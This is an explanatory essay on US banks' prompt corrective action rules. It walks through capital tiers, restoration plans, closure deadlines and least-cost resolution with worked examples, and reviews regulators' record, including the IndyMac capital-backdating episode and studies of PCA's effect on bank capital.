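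The longer grace period could matter more. A community bank that stops meeting the conditions can now keep using the simpler test for four quarters instead of two, provided its leverage ratio stays above 7%. It can use the grace period in no more than eight of any twenty quarters. Suppose a bank has a leverage ratio of 7.5%, no Tier 2 capital, and risk-weighted assets equal to 90% of its total assets. Its total risk-based ratio would be 8.3%, which would make it only adequately capitalized under the ordinary tests. During the grace period it still counts as well capitalized and does not have to report its risk-based ratio.

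### What a well or adequately capitalized bank may do

To see how the steps work, suppose a bank starts the year with $1,000 million in assets and $60 million in equity, then loses $22 million, $10 million and $10 million in the first three quarters.

| Quarter ending | Loss ($m) | Assets ($m) | Equity ($m) | Leverage ratio | Tier | Takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 31 | – | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | Well capitalized | January 30 |
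| March 31 | 22 | 978 | 38 | 3.9% | Undercapitalized | April 30 |
| June 30 | 10 | 968 | 28 | 2.9% | Significantly undercapitalized | July 30 |
| September 30 | 10 | 958 | 18 | 1.9% | Critically undercapitalized | October 30 |

For simplicity, all the equity is common equity, and the ratios use quarter-end assets instead of the average. Call Reports are due 30 days after the quarter ends. The bank's risk-weighted assets start at $550 million and fall with its losses. Its risk-based ratio starts at 10.9% and falls to 7.2%, 5.4% and then 3.5%, and none of these puts it in a lower tier than the table shows.

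In January, PCA restricts the bank very little. No insured bank may pay a dividend, buy back shares or pay its owners a management fee if doing so would leave it undercapitalized. A regulator can permit a buyback if the bank issues at least as much new stock or debt and ends up in better financial condition. This bank could pay out $16 million before its total risk-based ratio fell to 8%, below which it would be undercapitalized, although other capital rules would probably stop it sooner.

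An adequately capitalized bank faces the same limit on payouts. The main difference is in how it can raise money. Deposit brokers place customers' savings at banks around the country, often wherever the interest rate is highest. These brokered deposits helped weak thrifts grow in the 1980s. Under section 29 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, a well capitalized bank can accept them freely, an adequately capitalized bank needs a waiver from the FDIC, and a bank in any lower tier cannot accept them. Section 29 also limits the interest rates that banks below the top tier can offer on deposits.

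The bank in the example doesn't get this early warning, because a $22 million loss takes it from the first tier straight to the third in one quarter.

### What happens to an undercapitalized bank

On April 30, several restrictions take effect without any decision by the regulator. Under the Federal Reserve's version of the rule, eCFR's *Mandatory and discretionary supervisory actions under section 38*, they begin as soon as the bank has notice of its tier. The bank cannot pay dividends, and it cannot pay management fees to anyone who controls it. Without approval, it also cannot open a branch, buy a stake in another company or start a new line of business.

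It also cannot let its average assets in a quarter exceed the previous quarter's average unless the regulator has accepted its capital restoration plan, the growth fits the plan, and its ratio of tangible equity to assets is rising fast enough to restore adequate capital within a reasonable time. This rule makes it harder for a weak bank to gamble on a larger scale with new insured deposits.

The regulator must watch the bank closely, review whether the restrictions are working, and rule on the capital restoration plan. It may also impose any of the harsher steps designed for the next tier if it judges them necessary, and it may treat a bank as one tier lower because of unsafe practices. It is not required to do either for a bank that is merely undercapitalized and has an acceptable plan.

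### The capital restoration plan and the parent's guarantee

The bank generally has 45 days to file its plan, until June 14 in the example. The plan must list the steps the bank will take to become adequately capitalized, the capital level it will reach each year, and the kinds of business it will do. It must also explain how the bank will comply with the restrictions on it. The regulator generally has 60 days to decide, until August 13 if the bank files on its last day, and must send any plan it approves to the FDIC within another 45 days. The regulator can set a different filing date and extend its own time for review.

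A regulator can accept a bank's plan only if it rests on realistic assumptions, is likely to succeed, and would not appreciably increase the bank's risk. A plan to rebuild capital through speculative construction loans should fail the last condition, even if the bank's forecasts looked good.

Any company that controls the bank must also guarantee that the bank will comply with the plan. The guarantee lasts until the bank has been adequately capitalized for four quarters in a row. The company's liability is limited to 5% of the bank's assets when it became undercapitalized ($48.9 million here) or the amount the bank would need to meet its capital requirements when it breaks the plan, whichever is smaller.

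Suppose the bank breaks its plan when its equity is $28 million. The parent would owe the roughly $13.4 million needed to bring the bank's total risk-based ratio back to 8%. The 5% limit reduces what the parent owes only after much larger losses. If equity had fallen to minus $20 million, the bank would need about $57.6 million, but the parent would owe no more than $48.9 million. The limit protects the parent when the fund is most exposed. A guarantee is also worth no more than the parent can pay.

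Even if its capital has not fallen further, a bank is subject to the rules for a significantly undercapitalized bank when it misses the filing deadline, its plan is rejected, it fails to carry out the plan in any important respect, or its parent refuses to give the guarantee. This is one of the scheme's stricter features, because a bank cannot stay in the milder tier by doing nothing.

### What happens to a significantly undercapitalized bank

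The bank in the example falls to the fourth tier on July 30, when its regulator may still be considering the plan. All the earlier restrictions continue, and one more applies automatically. The bank needs its regulator's written approval to pay its senior executives a bonus or to raise their pay above its average for the year before the bank became undercapitalized. The regulator cannot give that approval if the bank has failed to submit an acceptable plan.

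From this point the regulator must do more than monitor. It has to take at least one action from a list in section 38, and the law presumes that it will take three of them:

- make the bank sell enough shares or debt to become adequately capitalized, or make it merge with another institution;
- restrict its dealings with affiliated companies;
- hold the interest rates it pays on deposits to the going rates in its region.

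The regulator can omit any of the three if it determines in writing that the action would not help resolve the bank's problems at the least long-term loss to the fund. It can order a merger only if legal grounds already exist for putting the bank into receivership, or into conservatorship, where an official runs the bank to preserve it. An order to sell shares works only if someone wants to buy them. The bank in the example would have to raise about $13.4 million from investors who could see that it had lost more than half its equity in six months.

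The remaining actions on the list are optional. The regulator can make the bank shrink, give up risky activities, sell or close a subsidiary, or stop taking deposits from other banks. It can require the parent to sell the bank or to get the Federal Reserve's permission before paying its own dividends. It can order a new board election, make the bank hire qualified executives, or impose any other requirement it thinks would work better.

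It can also make the bank dismiss directors and senior executives who had held office for more than 180 days when the bank became undercapitalized. This spares managers who joined recently, perhaps to rescue the bank. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a manual for the agency's staff, explains that officials can be dismissed for being unable to restore the bank's capital, even if they did not harm the bank, since somebody better qualified might restore it. Dismissed officials have ten days to ask for reinstatement, and they must prove that keeping them would materially strengthen the bank's ability to recover.

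The steps a regulator chooses to impose take longer than the automatic ones. The regulator normally sends the bank a notice of what it intends to order and allows at least 14 days for a reply. It can skip the notice if it thinks the case is urgent. The bank can then appeal, but the order usually stays in force during the appeal. Regulators can enforce a final order in court, and they can fine a bank that disobeys it and the people responsible.

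Regulators still use these powers on small banks. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve took PCA enforcement action against Small Business Bank in Kansas, which was significantly undercapitalized. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed warns that Kansas bank 'significantly undercapitalized'* that this was the Fed's third enforcement action against the bank since 2023. PCA works alongside a regulator's older powers, which do not depend on capital and can come first.

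### When a regulator must close a bank

On October 30, the bank in the example becomes critically undercapitalized, although it still has $18 million of equity on its books. It now needs the FDIC's written approval for much of what it might do in a last attempt to save itself, including major transactions outside its usual business, loans for deals financed heavily with debt, changes to its charter or accounting methods, and most dealings with affiliates. It also needs approval to give excessive pay or offer deposit rates well above those in its market.

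Sixty days later, on December 29, the bank must stop paying interest and principal on its subordinated debt, though unpaid interest can still build up. Keeping this money in the bank can reduce the fund's loss. The FDIC can make an exception only if the bank's regulator has chosen an alternative to receivership and the payment would serve the purpose of section 38.

The most important deadline comes 90 days after the bank becomes critically undercapitalized. By then the regulator must appoint a receiver or, if the FDIC agrees, a conservator. The regulator may take other action instead if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why that action would better limit the deposit insurance fund's long-term loss. The FDIC's manual gives the example of a recapitalization deal awaiting official approval.

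| Time limit | Date in the example | What is due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 days after notice of being undercapitalized | June 14 | Bank files its capital restoration plan |
| 60 days after filing | August 13 | Regulator accepts or rejects the plan |
| 60 days after becoming critically undercapitalized | December 29 | Payments on subordinated debt stop |
| 90 days | January 28 | Regulator appoints a receiver or conservator, or documents an alternative |
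| 180 days | April 28 | The alternative lapses unless the regulator renews it |
| 270 days | July 27 | A renewed alternative lapses unless the regulator renews it again |
| Calendar quarter beginning after 270 days | October to December | Receivership follows if the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average |

Each decision to use an alternative lasts at most 90 days. To renew it, the regulator must make a new decision and get the FDIC's agreement again. Renewals end if the bank's tangible equity averages 2% of assets or less during the "calendar quarter beginning 270 days after" the bank became critically undercapitalized. The regulator must then appoint a receiver.

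Even this test has an exception, but the conditions are much stricter than for the earlier delays. The regulator and the FDIC must agree on all of the following:

- the bank has positive net worth;
- it has substantially complied with an approved plan that requires steady improvement in its capital;
- it is profitable, or its earnings are rising in a way that the regulator expects to last;
- the share of its loans that are nonperforming, which broadly means that borrowers have stopped paying on time, is falling.

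The head of the regulator and the chair of the FDIC must also certify that the bank is viable and that they do not expect it to fail. The bank in the example would meet the first condition with its $18 million of equity. If it were still losing $10 million a quarter, it would fail the third condition and soon the first as well.

If the final test applies to the first full quarter after July 27, these deadlines would let a regulator with the FDIC's support keep the bank open until the end of December. That is 14 months after the bank became critically undercapitalized and 20 months after it entered the undercapitalized tier. Such a long delay requires several written decisions, whereas in the 1980s a regulator could delay simply by not acting.

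A regulator can also close a bank much earlier than section 38 requires. The FDIC's manual lists grounds for receivership that include being undercapitalized with no reasonable prospect of recovery, failing to submit an acceptable plan, and being unlikely to be able to meet depositors' withdrawals. A bank that runs out of cash can therefore go into receivership from any tier, even the top one. At the 2% threshold, closure becomes the default, and the regulator needs a documented reason for anything else.

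### Least-cost resolution and the systemic-risk exception

The 1991 Act also limited how the FDIC could resolve a failed bank. Before then, the agency could choose any method that cost no more than liquidating the bank. It often arranged for a buyer to take over all the deposits, including those above the insurance limit. The Act's least-cost resolution rule requires the FDIC to choose the cheapest of all possible methods. The agency must compare their costs in present-value terms, so that money recovered in five years counts for less than money recovered now, and document its assumptions.

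Suppose the bank in the example closes with assets of $958 million on its books and $940 million in deposits, of which $800 million are insured. Liquidating the assets would bring in about $910 million, 5% less than their book value. That would cover roughly 97 cents of each dollar of deposits. The FDIC would lose about $25.5 million and uninsured depositors about $4.5 million.

Suppose one bidder offers to take over all the deposits at a cost to the fund of $24 million, and another offers to take only the insured deposits at a cost of $20 million. Both offers are cheaper than liquidation, so the old rule would have allowed either. The 1991 rule requires the FDIC to accept the second, even though the first would protect every depositor for only $4 million more. The uninsured depositors are then left with claims on the receivership.

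This severity is deliberate, because it gives large depositors a reason to watch their banks. But it also makes them quicker to withdraw, and large depositors at other banks may do the same. Congress therefore added an exception for cases where the cheapest resolution could damage the wider economy.

At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and at least two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend this systemic-risk exception in writing. The Secretary of the Treasury, after consulting the President, must then find that following the least-cost rule would seriously harm economic conditions or financial stability, and that the proposed action would avoid or reduce that harm. Officials first used the exception in 2008, in some cases to help banks that were still open. In 2010 Congress restricted it to winding up banks already in receivership, and in March 2023 officials used it to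 protect all depositors at two failed banks.

The FDIC must recover any loss to the fund from such an action through a special levy on the industry, and GAO must review each decision to use the exception. These requirements are demanding because the exception weakens the discipline that the least-cost rule is meant to create. The deadlines in section 38 still apply, so a critically undercapitalized bank may still have to close on time when officials invoke the exception. Its shareholders can still lose everything, but other banks pay for losses that its uninsured depositors would otherwise have borne.

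## How can a bank or its regulator still put off the steps?

Section 38 leaves regulators little choice once a bank is in a low tier. Exceptions, such as extending the closure deadline, require written reasons and the FDIC's agreement. But the tier depends on the bank's capital, which depends on estimates by managers, auditors and examiners. A bank or regulator that wants to avoid a step may therefore find it easier to change an estimate, or leave it unquestioned, than to seek an exception.

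### From a loss to a change of tier

Some delay occurs even if everyone is honest. Suppose a bank has lent $20 million to a property developer whose apartments stop selling in January.

| Date | What happens | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 15 | Sales stop, and the loan is now worth $10 million less | None |
| May 1 | The developer misses a payment | None |
| June 30 | The quarter ends, and the bank still expects full repayment | None |
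| August 20 | A new appraisal persuades the bank that it will lose $10 million | The bank's books show $10 million less capital |
| September 4 | The bank's 15 days to report a possible change of tier run out | The regulator may change the tier |
| October 30 | The bank's third-quarter Call Report is due | The tier changes if it has not already |

If the bank had recognized the loss in March, its first-quarter report would have changed its tier by April 30. The reporting calendar therefore accounts for three and a half months of the delay, and the bank's optimism for up to six more. The duty to report important events within 15 days helps only after the bank accepts that it has lost money.

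A bank can fall through several tiers at once when it finally reports its losses. Rock Hill Bank and Trust went from well capitalized at the end of March 2002 to critically undercapitalized at the end of June, according to GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007). Banks seldom lose that much on loans in three months, so some of the losses had probably built up earlier.

### How examiners correct the figures

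Examiners can shorten the delay by checking a bank's records and making it restate its capital. In October 2001 the OCC's examination of NextBank, a credit card issuer, moved the bank from well capitalized straight to significantly undercapitalized. The OCC issued a PCA directive in November, and NextBank replied in December that it could not make up the shortfall. The OCC put the bank into receivership on February 7, 2002, less than four months after it had ranked as well capitalized.

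Corrections like this depend on examiners finding the problem and on their superiors acting on it. Superior Bank, a thrift that failed in 2001, had inflated the value of its residual assets, which are what a lender keeps after selling most of the income from a pool of loans to investors. OTS examiners knew of problems at the thrift in 1993. GAO and the Treasury's inspector general suggested that if the OTS had acknowledged the problems then, PCA would have started sooner and might have slowed the thrift's growth.

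Southern Pacific Bank administered its loans poorly, which led it to overstate its income and capital. FDIC examiners repeatedly told its managers to raise more capital, but its reported capital never fell to the critical level, so the 90-day closure deadline never applied. The bank's failure cost the insurance fund $93 million.

These cases are known because the banks failed and investigators went through their records. Other banks may have overstated their capital for a while and then recovered, so the failures show how the practice works but not how common it is.

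### Three ways to report too much capital

Managers have the most room for judgment in the allowance for loan losses. Suppose a bank has assets of $1,000 million, including loans of $600 million, and capital of $45 million after setting aside 1% of the loans for losses. Its leverage ratio is 4.5%, which makes it adequately capitalized. Its managers know that setting aside 3% instead would reduce its capital by $12 million and its ratio to 3.3%, which would make it undercapitalized.

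The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) describes such a case at a large California thrift that failed in July 2008. IndyMac's senior managers saw as early as 2004 that property values might fall, yet its allowance shrank as a share of its loans until 2007. In early 2008, an outside accountant found that the thrift's business units were calculating their allowances inconsistently, with little guidance from senior management.

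Accounting rules then required banks to set aside reserves only for losses that were already probable. A newer standard, which most smaller banks adopted in 2023, requires them to estimate losses over a loan's whole life. Banks must now recognize losses earlier, but their managers still make the estimate.

Accounting for bonds that a bank intends to hold to maturity also leaves room for judgment. These bonds stay on the books at roughly cost, and the rule in force in 2008 required a write-down only if a fall in value was "other than temporary", for instance because the issuer would probably not pay in full. A bank therefore had to judge whether it intended to keep the bonds and whether the issuer would pay.

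A similar distinction applies to loans. If a bank plans to sell a loan, it must record it at the lower of cost and market value, but it can keep other loans at cost, less the allowance. When buyers disappeared in late 2007, IndyMac moved $10.7 billion of loans from "held for sale" to "held to maturity". Without bids, nobody knew how large a discount a buyer would want. After the move, further falls in market prices did not reduce IndyMac's capital unless it decided that borrowers would not repay.

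The capital rules let most banks leave out some losses that their accounts include. Banks record available-for-sale securities, which are bonds they might sell before maturity, at market value, so a fall in price reduces the equity in their accounts. But when regulators rewrote the capital rules in 2013, they gave all but the largest banks a one-time option to exclude most of these unrealized gains and losses from regulatory capital. In 2019 they extended the option to most banks with less than $700 billion in assets.

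Suppose a bank has assets of $1,000 million and capital of $60 million, and its $250 million of bonds lose a tenth of their market value. If we ignore taxes and keep the denominator at $1,000 million, the bank's capital ratio depends on how it classifies the bonds and whether it has taken the option.

| Treatment of the bonds | Equity in the accounts ($m) | Capital for PCA ($m) | Leverage ratio | Tier by this ratio |
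| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Available for sale, losses counted | 35 | 35 | 3.5% | Undercapitalized |
| Available for sale, losses left out | 35 | 60 | 6.0% | Well capitalized |
| Held to maturity | 60 | 60 | 6.0% | Well capitalized |

The bonds would sell for the same price in all three rows. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 with unrealized losses about as large as its capital. It had used both of the treatments that keep such losses out of its capital ratio.

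Neither treatment involves deception, and the option leaves out gains as well as losses. The regulators who granted it were not sparing any particular bank, but they did decide, years in advance and for thousands of banks, that a certain kind of loss would not start the PCA steps.

The effect is strongest in a downturn. The inspectors general of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve said reported capital can mislead because asset values may fall faster than the reports can reflect, and because banks may delay write-downs.

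### The backdated capital at IndyMac

In 2008 a regulator helped IndyMac, a thrift, change its reported capital after the quarter had ended. IndyMac made or bought home loans, often without verifying borrowers' incomes, and sold them to investors. When it could no longer sell them, it relied more on brokered deposits, which grew from about $1.5 billion in August 2007 to $6.9 billion in March 2008. It could accept these deposits freely only if it was well capitalized, which required a total risk-based capital ratio of at least 10%.

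According to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009), the accounting firm Ernst & Young reviewed IndyMac's figures for the first quarter of 2008 and proposed several corrections. Together with others left over from its 2007 audit, these would have put the ratio for March 31 below 10%.

On a May 9 conference call with an Ernst & Young partner and the OTS's western regional director, IndyMac's chief executive asked whether the bank could count money its parent company was contributing in May as if it had arrived by March 31. The director agreed without obtaining any supporting documents. The parent paid in $50 million the same day. Its board had meant the money for the second quarter, but IndyMac recorded $18 million of it in the first, the amount it needed to stay in the top tier.

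This spared IndyMac from asking the FDIC for a waiver to accept brokered deposits. It also solved a problem with IndyMac's auditor, Ernst & Young, which would not have signed off on the quarter's figures unless IndyMac accepted several of the corrections. IndyMac needed that sign-off for a report due at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on May 15. Ernst & Young told the inspector general that it had accepted the backdating only because the OTS had approved it.

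A parent's promise of money can count as capital before the cash arrives, but only if the parent has signed an enforceable note before the quarter ends. IndyMac's parent had not signed one. The omission mattered because a note signed by March 31 would have committed the parent to a sum before anyone knew the size of the shortfall. Backdating let IndyMac work out the shortfall first and then report exactly enough capital to cover it. An OTS spokesman, William Ruberry, played down the omission, saying the cases amounted to "a piece of paper in a file", as reported in International Business Times' *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating*.

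IndyMac's own report to investors gave the OTS another reason to act in May. In it, the bank stated a ratio of 10.26% but disclosed that rating agencies had downgraded many of its mortgage securities in April. Under the new ratings, the ratio for March 31 would have been 9.27%. The Treasury Office of Inspector General concluded that the OTS could have used this disclosure to lower IndyMac's tier at once.

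Instead, the OTS waited until July 1 to classify IndyMac as adequately capitalized and restrict its brokered deposits. By then, depositors had begun a run, after a senator published a letter about the thrift's condition. The OTS closed IndyMac on July 11, and by the end of the year the FDIC expected the failure to cost the insurance fund $10.7 billion.

The backdating probably added little to this loss. It delayed the restriction on brokered deposits by about seven weeks, and the FDIC might have granted a waiver anyway. The inspector general blamed the failure mainly on years of unsound lending. The case is stronger evidence of how officials can behave under PCA, because the regional director had no power to waive the restriction but kept it from applying by approving a false date.

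The OTS identified five other thrifts that had backdated capital. The Treasury Office of Inspector General did not name them because they were still open.

| Thrift | Money arrived | Counted as of | What the OTS did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IndyMac | May 9, 2008 | March 31, 2008 | Approved the backdating in advance |
| Thrift 1 | August 5, 2008 | June 30, 2008 | Ordered it |
| Thrift 2 | July 29, 2008 | June 30, 2008 | Objected, then let it stand |
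| Thrift 3 | July 23, 2008 | June 30, 2008 | Found out too late to require a correction |
| Thrift 4 | January 11, 2007 | December 31, 2006 | Let it stand after a manager overruled the examiners |
| Thrift 5 | October 17 and November 20, 2007 | September 30, 2007 | Made the thrift reverse it |

Most of these thrifts wanted to stay above the 10% line. Thrift 2's chief financial officer told examiners that losing the top tier could cause a liquidity crisis, because the thrift depended on brokered deposits. Thrift 4 already had a ratio of 10.01% and used the extra money to report 10.07%. Thrift 3 turned out not to need its backdated capital, because it had been weighting some home loans at 100% instead of 50% and so had understated its ratio. There may have been other cases, since OTS staff did not routinely check for backdating.

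Two senior officials lost their positions, at least temporarily. The western regional director went on administrative leave and then retired. The OTS's senior deputy director had ordered the backdating at Thrift 1, even though a regional official warned that the thrift had no note to support it. The deputy director went on leave in March 2009. Wutkowski and Poirier's *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating by thrifts* identified him as Scott Polakoff, by then the agency's acting head.

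Tampering with the figures was therefore riskier for officials than open forbearance had been in the 1980s, when the Bank Board lowered its requirements. But the officials in the IndyMac case faced consequences only because the bank failed. SEC staff discovered the conference call when they went through the auditor's papers after the closure.

### Reclassifying a bank under section 38(g)

Regulators do not have to wait for reported capital to fall. Section 38(g) applies when a regulator finds that a bank is in an unsafe or unsound condition, or deems it to be engaging in an unsafe or unsound practice. An unsatisfactory examination rating for asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity can be enough. The regulator must first give the bank notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Under the U.S. Code, it may then do one of the following, depending on the bank's tier:

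- reclassify a well capitalized bank as adequately capitalized;
- apply some of the restrictions for undercapitalized banks to an adequately capitalized one, though it cannot demand a capital restoration plan;
- take any of the actions designed for significantly undercapitalized banks against an undercapitalized one.

A regulator cannot use section 38(g) to put a bank in the lowest tier, so it cannot start the closure deadline this way. Downgrading a top-tier bank under the section mainly restricts its brokered deposits and the interest rates it can offer.

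From 1992 until GAO reviewed the power in 2006, the OCC used it twice and the other three regulators never did. They told GAO they had little need for it because they could already use other enforcement actions against an unsafe bank, whatever its capital. A cease-and-desist order, for example, can cover several problems at once.

The First National Bank of Keystone, in West Virginia, which failed in 1999, is the best-known case of a regulator missing a chance to act sooner. The bank grew quickly through risky lending, and its inaccurate records hid its condition. In June 1998 the OCC made it correct its reported capital, which moved it from well capitalized to undercapitalized. The Treasury's inspector general found that the OCC could have reclassified the bank after an examination in late 1997, which would have restricted its brokered deposits about six months earlier. But the inspector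 general doubted that earlier action would have worked, because Keystone deliberately broke the restrictions once they applied.

Regulators also made little use of their power under section 38 to dismiss a weak bank's managers. By 2006 the FDIC had used it six times and the OCC once. The OCC suggested tying the power to a poor examination rating for management instead of to low capital, so that regulators could use it sooner. Regulators said they could often get unsuitable managers to resign just by reminding the board of its duties, but GAO could find no data on how often this happened.

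### The safety standards of section 39

Section 39 sets standards for matters other than capital. If a bank falls short of them, its regulator may ask for a plan to correct the fault. If the bank does not produce an acceptable plan or fails to carry it out, the regulator must issue a public order. This duty resembles the ones in section 38, but it arises only if the regulator has chosen to ask for a plan.

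Regulators had not used section 39 by September 1996, according to GAO's *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996). The guidelines were then only about a year old, and few banks were in trouble. Over the next decade the FDIC, the OCC and the OTS used it for narrow purposes, such as making banks prepare their computers for the year 2000 or comply with anti-money-laundering rules. The Federal Reserve never used it, preferring informal memorandums of understanding.

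Regulators told GAO that section 39 suited banks whose managers were willing and able to fix a specific problem. They preferred formal orders when a bank had several problems or its managers would not cooperate. From 1995 to 2005, the FDIC issued 288 cease-and-desist orders or written agreements for the kinds of problems section 39 covers, and the Federal Reserve issued 98. Regulators were acting on these problems, but largely through powers that let them decide when to start and what to demand.

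The inspectors general of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve found that section 39 had little effect on problem or failed banks between January 2006 and March 2010, as more banks got into trouble. The OCC used it to obtain plans from 21 institutions in that period, while the other regulators rarely used it.

Regulators prefer other tools, but these protect the insurance fund only if regulators use them in time. The OTS lowered IndyMac's ratings for asset quality and earnings from 2 to 4 in January 2008, which arguably gave it grounds to use section 38(g) four months before the backdating. Its own guidance also pointed toward formal enforcement against a thrift deteriorating so quickly. In April the examiner in charge considered a formal order but worried that the publicity would make it harder for IndyMac to raise capital. A superior replied that publicity should not affect the decision,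 according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General. The OTS still took no enforcement action until June, and its first was an informal memorandum of understanding.

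## Did banks become safer in the law's first fifteen years?

The steps in section 38 could protect the insurance fund even if regulators rarely took them, because a bank that wants to keep paying dividends has a reason to raise capital before it falls to a lower tier. American banks raised their capital quickly after Congress passed the law in December 1991, a year before the steps took effect. The table groups insured commercial banks by the new tiers and gives each group's share of all bank assets.

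| Tier at year end | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalized | 10,725 (43.3%) | 10,989 (87.5%) | 10,752 (96.2%) |
| Adequately capitalized | 807 (45.8%) | 335 (11.7%) | 171 (3.5%) |
| The three lower tiers | 388 (10.9%) | 142 (0.8%) | 48 (0.3%) |

*Assessing the Impact of Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk* (Aggarwal and Jacques, 1998) reports that commercial banks added more than $65 billion in equity in two years, an increase of 28%. Large banks changed the most, since the 807 banks in the second capital tier in 1991 held almost half of the industry's assets.

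The FDIC had predicted that the rules would affect 325 institutions with $230 billion in assets. A year after the rules took effect, less than 1% of banks were in the lower tiers, according to American Banker's *Upturn Made Plans for Early Intervention Irrelevant*. Some weak banks were no longer counted because they had failed. In 1992, 180 banks and thrifts failed.

### Was it the law or the recovery?

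Banks had other reasons to raise capital in these years. The Basel Accord, an international agreement that introduced risk-based capital ratios, took full effect at the end of 1992, when PCA did. The economy was also recovering from a recession. Benston and Kaufman noted that by the end of 1995 bank profits were at their highest since deposit insurance began. Profits that a bank doesn't pay out become capital, so capital ratios would probably have risen under the old law too.

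Aggarwal and Jacques tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing banks in different tiers. They followed 2,552 commercial banks with at least $100 million in assets from the end of 1990 to the end of 1993. They compared 1991, their baseline, with 1992, when banks knew the mandatory steps were coming, and 1993, when the steps were in force. If the law had an effect, weak banks should have raised their capital faster than similar well capitalized banks, and the gap should have widened after 1991.

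Their model estimated changes in capital and risk together, because each can affect the other. It also allowed for a bank's size, profits, starting capital and membership in a larger banking group. The gap widened. For an adequately capitalized bank with a leverage ratio of 4.5%, the estimates imply an extra increase of about 0.3 percentage points in 1991, 0.8 in 1992 and 0.9 in 1993. For an undercapitalized bank with a ratio of 3.5%, the increases over the same years are about 1.2, 1.7 and 1.9 points, though the last is less certain. Undercapitalized banks were therefore already catching up before the law, and they did so faster afterwards.

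Some economists had worried that banks forced to hold more capital would choose riskier assets to compensate. Aggarwal and Jacques found the opposite on one measure, the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets. Other things equal, this ratio rose 3.7 points more at undercapitalized banks than at well capitalized ones in 1991, then fell 3.7 points relative to well capitalized banks in 1993. But a bank can lower this ratio by swapping business loans for Treasury bonds, and the Basel rules rewarded the same swap. When Aggarwal and Jacques measured risk by nonperforming loans instead, most of the differences between tiers were not statistically significant.

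Akhigbe and Whyte, in *The impact of FDICIA on bank returns and risk*, also found from stock market data that the 1991 Act reduced banks' risk. Their result is for the whole Act, which, besides prompt corrective action, required more frequent examinations and tied insurance premiums to risk.

Comparing tiers removes only the influences that affected all banks alike. The Basel rules put the most pressure on banks with little capital, which were also the banks that PCA threatened, and Aggarwal and Jacques warn that this makes PCA's effect hard to isolate. Some banks may also have started preparing in 1991, after the Treasury proposed capital zones that February, which would distort the baseline and make the law's effect look too small. The estimates also leave out the worst cases, because a bank that closed during a year has no year-end figures.

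Higher profits clearly helped banks build capital. In each of the three years, a bank that earned an extra 1% of its assets raised its capital ratio by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points more. GAO found that 41% of banks and thrifts had at least twice the leverage ratio required for the top tier by 2005, up from 25% in 1992. PCA gives a bank little reason to raise its ratio from 6% to 10%, so high profits, cautious owners or pressure from investors probably explain much of that increase.

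The law probably pushed weak banks to rebuild faster in 1992 and 1993, but it is much less clear how much of the industry's recovery it caused.

### Would the thresholds have caught New England's failing banks?

To improve on existing supervision, the steps also had to start sooner than regulators would have acted anyway. A wave of bank failures in New England just before the rules took effect let economists check what PCA would have changed.

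In *Will Legislated Early Intervention Prevent the Next Banking Crisis?*, Peek and Rosengren (1996) studied 512 New England banks between 1989 and 1992. They compared the quarter in which a bank's leverage ratio first fell below 4%, the threshold for undercapitalized banks, with the date of any formal order against it. Regulators placed 169 of the banks under cease-and-desist orders or written agreements.

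| When the order came | Banks |
| --- | --- |
| The bank never fell below 4% | 78 |
| Before the bank fell below 4% | 45 |
| In the same quarter | 21 |
| After the bank fell below 4% | 22 |
| The bank was already below 4% before 1989 | 3 |

PCA would have applied before regulators acted at only 22 of these banks, not counting the few already below the line. Twelve of the 22 later failed. Regulators were slow mainly because their last examination of these banks was, on average, more than a year old when the banks fell below 4%. All but one received an order as a result of the next examination. Peek and Rosengren concluded that PCA had been "oversold", and that the 1991 Act's requirement for more frequent examinations was more likely to help.

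Another 39 banks fell below 4% and never received a formal order. Most of the 20 that didn't fail merged with affiliated banks. The 19 that failed are the best candidates for banks that PCA might have helped, but they closed soon after falling below 4%, filing an average of only 2.5 more quarterly reports. The FDIC's *History of the Eighties* (1997) likewise reports that supervisors had usually restricted troubled banks before PCA would have required it.

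The New England results may make the old system look somewhat better than it was, because Peek and Rosengren dated each order from the start of the examination that led to it rather than from its later signing. The sample also covers a period just after the thrift disaster, when regulators had good reason to be strict. Congress wrote PCA partly to constrain regulators who would rather wait, but these data cannot show how much it would have done so, or whether banks would have raised capital sooner to avoid the new tiers. The study dealt only with early intervention, but Peek and Rosengren expected that the separate duty to close banks early would reduce the cost of failures.

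In a companion article, *The Use of Capital Ratios to Trigger Intervention in Problem Banks*, Peek and Rosengren tested different warning signs on the 77 New England banks that failed between 1988 and 1994.

| Warning sign | Failed banks flagged more than a year ahead | All banks flagged | Flagged banks that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Composite examination rating of 4 or worse | 58 | 224 | 75 |
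| Leverage ratio below 5% | 55 | 183 | 77 |
| Leverage ratio below 4% | 40 | 136 | 75 |

The 4% line flagged about half of the failed banks more than a year before they failed. Examiners' ratings flagged three-quarters of them that early, but also flagged 149 banks that did not fail, compared with 61 for the 4% line. Some of the 149 may have survived because regulators stepped in, so not all were necessarily false alarms.

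Capital ratios were a late sign of trouble largely because banks often set aside enough money for bad loans only after an examination. Jones and King (1995), in *The implementation of prompt corrective action*, had already argued that capital ratios often failed to identify severely troubled banks in time. They suggested correcting the risk-based ratios by assuming larger losses on "classified" loans, which examiners have marked as unlikely to be repaid in full, and by giving these loans higher risk weights.

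### What happened to banks in the lower tiers

GAO checked twice whether regulators took the required steps. Its 1996 review covered 61 undercapitalized banks supervised by the OCC and the Federal Reserve. It found that the two agencies had generally followed section 38, including by obtaining capital restoration plans and closing critically undercapitalized banks within 90 days.

By the second review, published in 2007, few banks remained in the lower tiers. GAO counted 1,235 institutions there in 1992 and 14 in 2005. It counted by quarter, so a bank that changed tiers within a year could appear more than once. Between 2001 and 2005, 157 institutions spent at least one quarter in a lower tier, and GAO examined the files of 24.

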